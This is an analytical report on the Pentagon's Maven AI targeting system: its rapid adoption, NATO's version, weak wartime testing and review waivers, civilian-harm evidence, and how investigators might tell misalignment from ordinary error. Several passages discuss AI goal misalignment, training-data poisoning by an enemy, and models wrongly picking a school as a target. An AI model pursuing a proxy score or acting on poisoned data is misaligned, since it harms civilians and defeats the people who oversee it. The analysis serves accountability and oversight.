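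In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year Maven contract with Palantir for up to $480 million, which at first covered five combatant commands. A year later it raised the ceiling, the most it may spend under the contract, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network. That one-year request exceeds the Palantir contract's entire ceiling, though CSIS does not give Maven's share.

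The number of Maven users has also grown quickly, though less suddenly than some reports suggest. Tom's Hardware gave "more than 20,000" as the current figure in March 2026, but CSIS dates that figure to May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000, roughly five times the May 2025 figure. Mazol connected the latest increase with the war against Iran. But the number had already more than doubled in the eight months before January, so it would probably have kept rising without the war.

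About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). That is a small part of the Corps, and the count does not measure how often each Marine used it. Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that Maven is one of several tools it uses to streamline decisions. Central Command, whose answer would have been the most informative, referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to comment.

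On October 1, the Marine Corps extended its Maven licenses to all of its commands, including the reserves, on every unclassified, secret and top-secret network they are authorized to use. Previously, only certain units could get accounts, and only on the secret-level network. An order to switch Maven off would now affect many more offices than it would have a year ago.

### The program-of-record deadline

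On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by September 30, which would give it its own approved, multi-year budget line. His memo contained almost two dozen instructions, including moving oversight from the NGA to Stanley's office and moving all Maven contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. That agreement has a $10 billion ceiling and had already combined 75 Palantir contracts.

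It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On September 22, Harper still described the transition as something Feinberg had directed. The new Marine licenses took effect on the first day of the next fiscal year, which is consistent with a completed transition, but a service can buy licenses without one. Vincent's October 20 report on the licenses does not mention a completed transition. Feinberg had allowed officials to adjust the timeline if a step would disrupt Maven for troops, so the Pentagon could have missed the deadline without disobeying him.

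Maven's budget category makes little difference to a commander who wants to shut the system down immediately. It would matter more to an official who wanted to end Maven permanently, because that would mean canceling a funded program that commands had planned around.

A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rushed transition had probably left many security flaws, but did not identify a specific one. Wider use makes any flaw more serious and also makes a shutdown more disruptive.

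### The war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026, produced the most quoted numbers about Maven:

| Period | Targets struck with Maven's help | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | CSIS |
| First 96 hours | more than 2,000 | Defense officials, via Terrill |
| 38 days | 13,000 | Stanley, via Harper |

If all three figures are about right, the military struck 1,000 targets on the first day and then averaged about 330 a day for the rest of the period, probably because it began with a list its analysts had prepared before the war. If so, the first day is poor evidence of how fast a staff with Maven can find new targets. CSIS calls the first-day total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not name the earlier campaign it used for comparison.

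Aircraft, munitions and approvals probably limited the campaign more than Maven's speed did. The NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in March that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Over the 38 days, the military struck about 14 targets an hour. The two figures count different things, and officers presumably reject many recommendations, but the gap is large. A staff that lost most of Maven's speed might therefore lose a much smaller share of its strikes. Strikes on mobile missile launchers would be the likely exception, since a slow staff may find the launchers only after they have moved.

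People disagree about how much of the war AI ran. Some viewers of Stanley's public demonstration concluded that AI was running it, but the former senior official who spoke to DefenseScoop flatly denied this. The official accounts don't settle the question. Terrill reports that officials say they used Maven "to identify and bomb" the first 2,000 targets, which suggests that it found them. Stanley said that Maven "helped" strike 13,000, which could mean that it found targets nobody knew about or that it showed officers buildings analysts had listed years earlier. The Pentagon has not published how many targets fall into each group, so the totals are weak evidence of dependence on the AI.

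### Older systems and new habits

A staff that switches Maven off needs other systems to go back to. Croxton reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that, according to Stanley, Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. Stanley had put the number at eight or nine in his demonstration.

"Replaced" could mean that the military shut the old systems down, in which case somebody would have to rebuild them, or only that people stopped using them. A staff could return to unused systems within hours, provided that the systems still receive current data and enough people remember how to use them. It is unclear which meaning applies to most of the old systems, and a commander would need to find out before ordering Maven to be stood down. Maven draws on the sensors and databases behind the old systems and does not replace them.

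As a small example, the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Marines still know how to write a report and email it, but if Maven went offline, every headquarters would have to agree on where to send the reports and in what format, and someone would have to combine them by hand. This work would be a nuisance in peacetime and could take up the first day of a crisis.

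Maven is also spreading beyond targeting. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgeting among the new uses. Each gives another office a reason to object to a full shutdown. If the weapon recommender were suspected of a fault, for example, supply officers would reasonably object to losing their inventory tools, and it would usually be better to restrict only the recommender.

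The US military also increasingly trains staff on the assumption that they will have Maven. National Guard personnel were taking a Maven class in February, and the Marine Corps has told its commands to name someone to lead the system's introduction. Such courses are sensible if Maven remains available, but officers may spend less time practicing the older methods they would need without it.

### Twenty people for two thousand

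Supporters of Maven often say that about 20 people using it can match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If so, a staff that switched it off would need roughly 2,000 more people to do the same work.

The earliest published source appears to be Probasco's August 2024 policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her team interviewed current and former members of the 18th Airborne Corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and also attended a development exercise. Many of the interviewees had worked on the system they were describing. The brief does not attribute quotations, to protect the interviewees.

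Probasco compared the corps's performance in the Scarlet Dragon exercises with that of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which dealt with targets that might soon move or disappear. She notes that many people consider this cell the most efficient in US military history, so she did not choose an easy rival. The comparison has other problems:

- The 20 people were in an exercise and the 2,000 were in a war. In an exercise, the organizers decide what there is to find.
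- Probasco counts 20 people *in* the new cell, but writes that the old one "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. Some of the 2,000 may have supported the cell from outside. The 20 had outside support too, including the engineers who built and maintained their software.
- She does not define "performance." It could mean targets per hour, minutes per target or accuracy. The brief leaves out operational details on purpose, because the military was using Maven.
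- The cells worked two decades apart. Better satellites and faster networks would have helped the newer one even without AI.

The claim lost these details as it spread, and an exercise result from one American corps became a description of an alliance headquarters. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), citing the Financial Times, describes 20 to 50 soldiers doing the work of hundreds or even thousands. By the summer of 2026, 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* was reporting that 20 operators at NATO could now do the analysis that had once taken about 2,000 specialists.

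Speed and staffing figures also don't measure errors. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. These figures are old and the models have probably improved. But a small cell that handles the same volume as a large one does not perform as well if it makes more errors.

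The ratio of one to a hundred is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion about dependence holds without it. Even if the true ratio is one to ten, a cell of 20 that lost Maven would immediately need 180 more trained people or have to handle fewer targets. The United States could have accepted handling fewer targets in Iran, despite some drawbacks, by bombing more slowly. A country defending itself against nightly attacks can't slow down, because the attacker sets the pace.

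### NATO's version

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) finalized the purchase of a NATO version of Maven on March 25, 2025. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took only six months from setting out the requirement, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. It may have been fast partly because there was no competition. A representative of SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, told the defense publication Janes that the allies had agreed to buy only from Palantir and that nine NATO nations were already using Maven.

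NATO's Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026, according to Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO's security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, can now use it for exercises, missions and all its other activities. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* (November 30) describes only an "initial" capability, but NATO's own statement is the better authority. The Forces News article also reports that Maven is now available to everyone in Allied Command Operations.

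"Full technical operational capability" means the system meets the command's requirements, not that the staff can't work without it. In March 2026, Vice Admiral James Morley of NATO's Norfolk headquarters, which did not yet have Maven, told Janes that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding" what the system could do for it. NATO's Maven now has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. The task force behind it had eight people and planned to double in size.

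Data sharing could make NATO more dependent on Maven than the United States is. A member state that gives NATO an image can restrict its use, for example by marking it "not for targeting." Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's AI chief, told SIGNAL Media that he can attach this rule to the image so that it never appears in the targeting part of the system. Previously, the alliance relied on people to remember the restrictions. The American version has a related tool that uses a language model to help staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies. If NATO switched Maven off, officers would have to check members' restrictions by hand, and a cautious ally might share less until it trusted those checks.

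NATO runs its version of Palantir's Maven Smart System on its own servers in its own data centers, with its own personnel, and decides when to update it. The alliance can also choose among AI models, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. If Palantir withdrew, NATO could presumably keep running the version it had, at least until something broke. France and Germany still worry about depending too heavily on an American company, 24 Канал reports, while Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands supported the system's introduction.

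NATO is also building Maven into its exercises. The Joint Warfare Centre, which runs many of them, brought in Maven instructors in 2025, and its commander described including the system as an operational necessity. In Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the center used Maven to automate parts of the exercise script and the opposing force's responses. Planners who wanted staffs to practice without Maven would have to find another way to do this work or let the center keep using Maven to run the exercise.

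Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira* reports that Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, says NATO would use Maven to build its picture of the situation and select targets in a war with Russia. He also says Palantir is already on every screen in SHAPE's operations center. Mosley sells the system, and Colonel Arnel David, the task force director responsible for introducing it, describes a slower change. David told Forces News that the generals and admirals support Maven but many officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint, an attitude he considers dangerous. Part of NATO's staff therefore still works without Maven, so NATO could probably switch it off today with less disruption than Mosley's account implies.

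## What is known about reliability when a system is fielded in wartime

Before deciding whether to stand down a suspect system, a minister needs to know how often it goes wrong, as well as what would stop working without it. For most AI-enabled systems now used in war, no independent error rate is public. The army may not have a good one either, because in wartime it often fields a system before anyone has had time to measure how often it fails.

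### What testing normally establishes

In peacetime, testers measure how often a system raises false alarms and how often it misses. They need many test objects whose identity they already know, so that they can mark each answer right or wrong. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that an air defense program mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for an enemy would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, so tests in clear weather would be poor evidence of how the program performs in fog.

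An army under nightly attack rarely has time for such testing and may not have the right targets to test against. SkyFall tested its AI interceptor against a replica Shahed before Russia switched much of its attack to jets, so a good result against the replica would be weak evidence of how the interceptor performs against jets. Russian drones also keep changing, so the results of a six-month test could be accurate only for older models.

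SkyFall also ran the test itself. A company has a reason to choose good weather and an easy target, and independent testers are useful in large part because they choose conditions the company would avoid.

Combat makes up for some of this, because it supplies thousands of real targets a month. But units record successes better than errors. A crew sees the explosion when its interceptor destroys a Shahed, but if recognition software fails to recognize a drone that later crashes in a field, nothing may connect the crash to the software.

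UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports an extreme example, which the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described to New Scientist. He said that about two years earlier, Ukrainians had launched ten AI-controlled quadcopters at Russian positions near Bakhmut, with no radio link and no video. Operators then flew other drones into the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only evidence for the attack. If it is accurate, the inspection could show what the drones had hit, but not what they had ignored or nearly attacked.

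### The American review and its exits

US Directive 3000.09 sets out detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. A military organization that wants to develop one must take it through a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive neither bans such weapons nor requires a "human in the loop."

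The review has two stages, one before formal development begins and another before fielding, according to the defense website War on the Rocks. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a digest of the 2023 version, includes a requirement that the weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability, among other qualities, "under realistic conditions." The Pentagon's operational test office has a seat on the working group that advises the senior officials, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

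The deputy secretary of defense may waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need," a phrase that Breaking Defense (2023) found in both the old and new versions of the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. In a major war, almost any useful weapon could qualify. The military could still test a weapon with a waiver, but the senior officials would not have to examine the results before troops used it.

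It is unclear how often anyone has needed the waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. In the seven years since, the Pentagon has become much keener on autonomy.

The exemptions may matter more than the waiver. According to War on the Rocks, systems for protecting bases and ships are exempt on the grounds that existing reviews are sufficient for them. These are the American systems most similar to the air defenses Ukraine relies on. Maven probably falls outside the review too, since people nominate and approve the targets. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means, which makes it harder to say which systems need the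 review.

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress, according to an article reposted on SoylentNews. Lawmakers would then learn that a weapon had skipped the review, but they still wouldn't have the missing evidence. An exempt weapon needs no waiver, so it would presumably not appear in the reports.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in September, and in November there was still no public sign of a new version. The memorandum also requires tests of AI systems for security and reliability, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. But Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*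 points out that it leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. The people who judge a system would then often be the ones who had decided to use it.

### Fewer independent testers

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's main internal check on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved its staff, according to a March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, relayed by SoylentNews. He also closed the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The military services run most tests themselves, so halving the office's staff doesn't necessarily halve the number of tests. But the office oversees those tests, and it now has fewer people who can challenge a service's conclusions.

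The Pentagon is also setting up new organizations for autonomous weapons. One of them, Joint Task Force Autonomous Warfare, will handle operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Combining these jobs should speed up fixes, since the testers will hear directly from the users. It also gives the task force a reason to be lenient when testing a weapon it wants to deploy.

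In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps staff apply its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February.

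The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the answers about monitoring are still worrying. An army that shortens its tests before fielding a system can partly make up for this by measuring how the system performs afterwards, but only if it assigns someone to do so.

### Ukraine's rules

Ukraine's Defense Ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, UNITED24 Media reported in August 2026. But the country had no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it apparently had no public standard for how reliable the software must be before a unit receives it.

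Some testing takes place under attack. Trials of Ai-Petri's target-assignment program in Odesa and elsewhere, for example, involve real Russian drones and jamming, which no test range can fully reproduce. But if the interception rate in Odesa rises during a trial, the cause may be the software, or it may be that the Russians sent slower drones that week.

The ministry's rule relies on the person who verifies the target to catch errors that testing missed. Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, doubts that this works. He told UNITED24 Media that operators almost always come under pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He is probably right when the target is a jet, but he may be overstating the problem for slow drones, which give the operator time to look.

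### The Airwars study of Somalia

The most direct independent attempt to assess AI-assisted strikes concerns Somalia. The American military introduced Maven's computer vision at the Baledogle air base there in December 2017, years before Maven became the platform it is now. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compared alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the study's figures from the version that The Intercept published. The deaths per 100 strikes are calculated from those figures.

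| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to both, since one of its aims was to find more targets.

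The change in the last row could easily be due to chance because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine strikes, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

Any of several other changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities," which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

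The study therefore can't show that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi doesn't claim that it did. He writes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible," because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to people who say that AI protects civilians, but it doesn't prove them wrong, because the looser rules might have led to even more deaths without Maven.

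Palantir responded that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war but gave no figures. The Intercept's article contained no reply from the Pentagon, the only party likely to have the list of AI-assisted strikes.

Maven's accuracy in Somalia is unknown. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Given the low figures in new terrain, a later model that scores 60% in tests on familiar images could still do much worse in the next war, in a different landscape.

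The Pentagon may not have complete records either. After American strikes in Iraq in February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. The Pentagon later admitted the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command later said it "did not know" what part AI had played in the strikes, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If that answer was honest, the military could not work out an error rate for these strikes.

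Outsiders can test commercial models themselves. In November 2026, the Azerbaijani news site Minval reported that the American start-up Vals AI had asked leading American and Chinese models to pick targets in simulated operations, and that the models could not reliably distinguish military targets from civilian ones. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 chose a school in the Iranian city of Minab in 70% of runs. These general-purpose models lacked the data feeds and human checks of a military system, so the results don't measure Maven's error rate. But they suggest that an army shouldn't assume such a model can recognize a school just because it is good at other work.

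### The argument for fielding first

The best argument for fielding untested systems is that people also die while a system is being tested. For illustration, if new software raised the share of jet-powered drones Ukraine stops from 66% to 76%, a two-month test at October's rate of about 125 jets a day would let through roughly 750 that the software would have stopped. Hoskins has doubts about human control but accepts that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has.

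The Pentagon has applied a version of this argument to its own drone defenses. In a memo signed on September 28, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials can grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and they must accept relevant test results from other services and agencies. The Pentagon had reissued the memo by November 10, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

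Two of the memo's provisions could cause trouble. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. The published summaries mention no such requirement for approvals, so a cautious official has more paperwork. The services are also barred from repeating a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. It is unclear whether a change in the enemy's drones counts if the American system stays the same. The department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that the memo does not authorize compromises to public safety.

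The argument for speed depends on the software working, which is what the test is meant to check. If the software instead lowered the interception rate for jets by ten percentage points, a two-month delay would prevent about 750 jets from getting through.

Ukraine could often get much of the evidence without the delay. In the same example, it could give the software to half of its air defense sectors, chosen at random, and compare the two halves after two weeks. Each half would face nearly 900 jets, and a ten-point difference would be far too large to be due to chance. If the software worked, Ukraine would miss about 90 interceptions during the trial, compared with 750 during the two-month test. Commanders might reasonably resist random assignment because they would want the new software where the attacks are heaviest, but placing it that way would spoil the comparison.

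A trial like this measures common outcomes but would be almost useless for measuring rare errors, such as firing at a friendly aircraft. Even 3,000 trials without such an error would leave the error's true rate uncertain. A government that fields a weapon quickly has to accept that it won't know how often the weapon makes its worst mistakes.

### Doubting a system with no baseline

The missing measurements matter most when somebody later suspects a fault. Suppose officers tell the minister that the sound-recognition software missed nine drones last night. If earlier tests showed that it misses about nine on such a night, the software is probably no worse than before, and the minister has to decide whether nine is tolerable. If the tests showed two, either the software has a new fault or the Russians have changed something. Without tests, the minister can't tell which is true. Engineers can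 still investigate how the software missed a particular drone, but that won't show whether misses have become more common.

The minister also needs to know how well people would do the same job, but that information can be lost too. SoylentNews reports that Whitworth, the NGA's director, said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. If analysts stop producing the same reports, nobody will have a current human error rate to compare with the machine's.

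In such a dispute, the system's supporters can call the nine misses ordinary, its critics can call them proof of a fault, and neither can prove the other wrong. The system will then usually stay in service, because only switching it off requires a decision. American rules would not force that decision either. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that nothing obliges the Pentagon to pause and commission an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

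An army that fielded a system without a baseline can still build one later. If units have saved the raw sound recordings, engineers can label a few thousand of them by hand, run the software on them and count its errors, perhaps within days. They can also run an older version on the same recordings to see whether an update increased the errors. If nobody saved the recordings, the minister can order units to start tonight, but collecting enough will take weeks, and engineers won't be able to use the new recordings to find out why the nine drones got through.

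## Telling misalignment from ordinary combat error

Saved recordings can show whether a system's mistakes have become more common, but they are less useful for explaining a particular mistake. Suppose Ukraine's air defense software sends an interceptor into a friendly helicopter. The minister wants to know before the next attack whether this was an accident of the kind that happens in every war or a sign that the software is pursuing the wrong goal. Engineers can offer at least six ordinary explanations besides misalignment, and the crash may have destroyed much of the evidence needed to tell which is right.

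### Seven explanations for a wrong strike

| Explanation | What would favor it | Does the evidence survive combat? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor fault | Other sensors tracked the object correctly, and the suspect one repeats the error in a quiet hour | Often, if the sensor is on the ground and engineers test it before anyone repairs it |
| Jamming or deception | Several sensors in one area failed together, or searchers find the remains of a decoy | Only if a receiver recorded the signal at the time; decoys may fall in enemy territory |
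| Bad data | A flight plan, map or identification code was wrong or out of date | Usually, unless a later update overwrote it |
| Crew mistake | The screen showed the right information and the crew acted against it | Partly; logs keep the button presses, but witnesses may be dead, confused or afraid of punishment |
| A model outside its training conditions | The software makes the same mistake on similar recordings and does well on familiar ones | Yes, if the unit saved the raw recording and the exact software version |
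| Enemy tampering | The software in the field differs from the approved copy, or the training data contains planted examples | Often on a server, though a skilled intruder deletes the logs |
| Misalignment | The mistakes persist in good conditions and raise the score that the developers trained the software to raise | Only as a pattern across many strikes |

Engineers would normally work through these by elimination:

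1. They compare the suspect sensor's recording with what other sensors recorded. If one radar tracked a missile where two others tracked a helicopter, the trouble began in that radar or in a signal aimed at it.
2. They check the data that reached the software from elsewhere. Western forces change their IFF codes on a schedule, so a helicopter with yesterday's code looks unidentified even if every machine is working.
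3. They replay the saved inputs through a clean copy of the same software. If the clean copy identifies the helicopter correctly, they look for tampering or a failure of the computer in the field.
4. If the clean copy repeats the mistake, they try similar recordings. A model that fails only with helicopters flying low over snow has probably had too few of them in its training data.
5. They compare the log of what the screen displayed with what the crew did.

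Every step depends on saved data. Command software running on a server may preserve nearly all of it. Terminal guidance is the worst case, because the strike destroys the drone's camera, computer and software. If jamming also stopped the drone from sending video, engineers have nothing to replay.

None of the five steps tests for misalignment. Engineers would start to suspect it if the sensors, data, crew and computer had all worked and the software still selected the wrong target. In wartime they can rarely establish all of that, so they could neither confirm nor rule out misalignment for most single strikes. Ordinary failures deserve much more initial suspicion because they have caused losses, while nobody has yet proven a wartime case of misalignment.

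The explanations also overlap. A decoy works best against a model whose training included no decoys, so deception and unfamiliar conditions can both contribute to the same error. Tampering can also produce a kind of misalignment. If an enemy slips thousands of mislabeled pictures into the training data, the model may competently do what the enemy wants. The army would still want to know whether tampering was the cause, because shutting out the intruder and retraining on clean data would not correct a goal that its own developers chose badly.

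### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on March 2, 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. No public evidence connects the shootdown with AI. The case is useful here because the public still does not know the cause, even though investigators had surviving crews, wreckage on friendly soil and video.

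US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" the same day. Its statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), mentions simultaneous attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and leaves the cause to an investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* pointed out that CENTCOM had not specified whether the shots came from the ground or the air. Many people took the statement to mean that a missile battery on the ground had fired, but a country's air defenses also include its fighters.

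Within two days, suspicion had moved to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Three people familiar with initial reports told The Wall Street Journal that a single F/A-18 was responsible, and a US official told the paper that the jet's pilot had launched three missiles. The defense website TWZ repeated this account in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) but could not confirm it independently. Air & Space Forces Magazine's own sources also suspected Kuwaiti aircraft, though some of them may also have been the Journal's sources.

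The physical evidence fits this account fairly well. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) describes a video in which one F-15E flies straight and level until it explodes. The F-15E has a receiver that warns its crew of radar-guided missiles but no sensor for heat-seeking ones, so the crew might well have been unaware of a heat-seeking missile. The explosion also looked small, which fits the 9.4-kilogram warhead of the heat-seeking Sidewinder that an F/A-18 can carry better than the 20- to 40-kilogram warheads of the radar-guided alternatives. The jet in the footage had lost both its vertical tails, and a former Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested shots from behind.

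This is decent evidence for a heat-seeking missile, but weaker evidence that an F/A-18 fired it. If the jets were low enough, soldiers on the ground could have hit them with shoulder-fired missiles, which also seek heat and have small warheads. TWZ thought heavier surface-to-air missiles were unlikely but did not rule them out.

Even if the pilot fired, any of several causes in the table could explain the shootdown. Wrong codes or a faulty IFF set could explain why the F-15Es did not register as friendly. But The Aviationist notes that Western procedure then requires the pilot to identify the aircraft by eye, and the former Air Force pilot said it is hard to mistake an F-15E for an Iranian aircraft. He added that a missing code does not justify firing without some sign of hostile intent. So at least two checks probably failed, the electronic and the visual, and the pilot then repeated the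 error twice. Fear may have contributed, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before and more drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace.

The latest official finding, in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, lists the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire and cites CENTCOM's report from March. It does not identify who fired or explain why. The Pentagon's inspector general published a report on the war in September, but its assessment of equipment losses covered only April to June, which left out the shootdown. In late September, the Brazilian aviation journalist Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that the factors behind the misidentification were still not fully explained. No official account of the cause had appeared by early December.

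Investigators may know much more than they have published. They could interview the Kuwaiti pilot and examine the IFF equipment, and both governments have reasons not to embarrass an ally during a war. A minister with access to the file would be better informed than the public, but one deciding on the night of March 2 would have had only the first reports. If later reports are right, the first ones led many people to suspect the wrong kind of weapon.

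New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) had already treated the shootdown as a warning about AI by March 5. The article mentions the report about the F/A-18 but considers a Patriot missile the more likely cause, though it acknowledges that the public may never learn whether software or people were at fault. If an F/A-18 pilot fired the missiles, standing down Kuwait's Patriots in response would have weakened the country's defense against Iranian ballistic missiles and left F/A-18 crews flying with the same equipment and habits.

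Other American inquiries have also been slow to reach the public. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a threat as it prepared to land on its carrier, and shot it down. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) could report the Navy's findings only a year later. They blamed both rushed training and failed equipment, so an investigator who stopped at the first plausible cause would have left the other unfixed.

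Misses can be even harder to explain, because a radar that fails to detect a drone records no track for engineers to examine. The Army's review of the drone attack that killed the six soldiers took nine months to come out. The nearly 400-page review found that neither radar nor any other defense detected the drone. Its public parts say little about how to prevent another such attack, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Straits Times.

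### Three mistakes in 400 engagements

If single strikes are hard to explain, a minister could count mistakes instead. Suppose a sound system makes a wrongful engagement 0.5% of the time and a faulty one 1% of the time. Before seeing any results, the engineers put the chance that their system is faulty at 2%. They then find that 3 of 400 engagements were wrongful.

A sound system would make 2 on average and a faulty one 4, so 3 is an unhelpful number. The likelihood ratio measures how unhelpful. It is the probability of this result if the system is faulty, divided by its probability if the system is sound:

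(0.01 / 0.005)³ × (0.99 / 0.995)³⁹⁷ ≈ 8 × 0.135 ≈ 1.08

The three mistakes are 8 times as likely if the system is faulty, while the 397 correct engagements are about 7.4 times as likely if it is sound. Together they multiply the odds that the system is faulty by about 1.08. The engineers began with a suspicion of 2%, or odds of 2 to 98, and the update raises it to about 2.2%, so they have learned almost nothing from the 400 engagements about whether the system is faulty.

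| Wrongful engagements in 400 | Likelihood ratio | A 2% suspicion becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 1.08 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 8.8 | 15% |
| 9 | 71 | 59% |

A fault would become more likely than not only at nine mistakes. A system that really had the 1% error rate would make nine or more mistakes in 400 only about 2% of the time.

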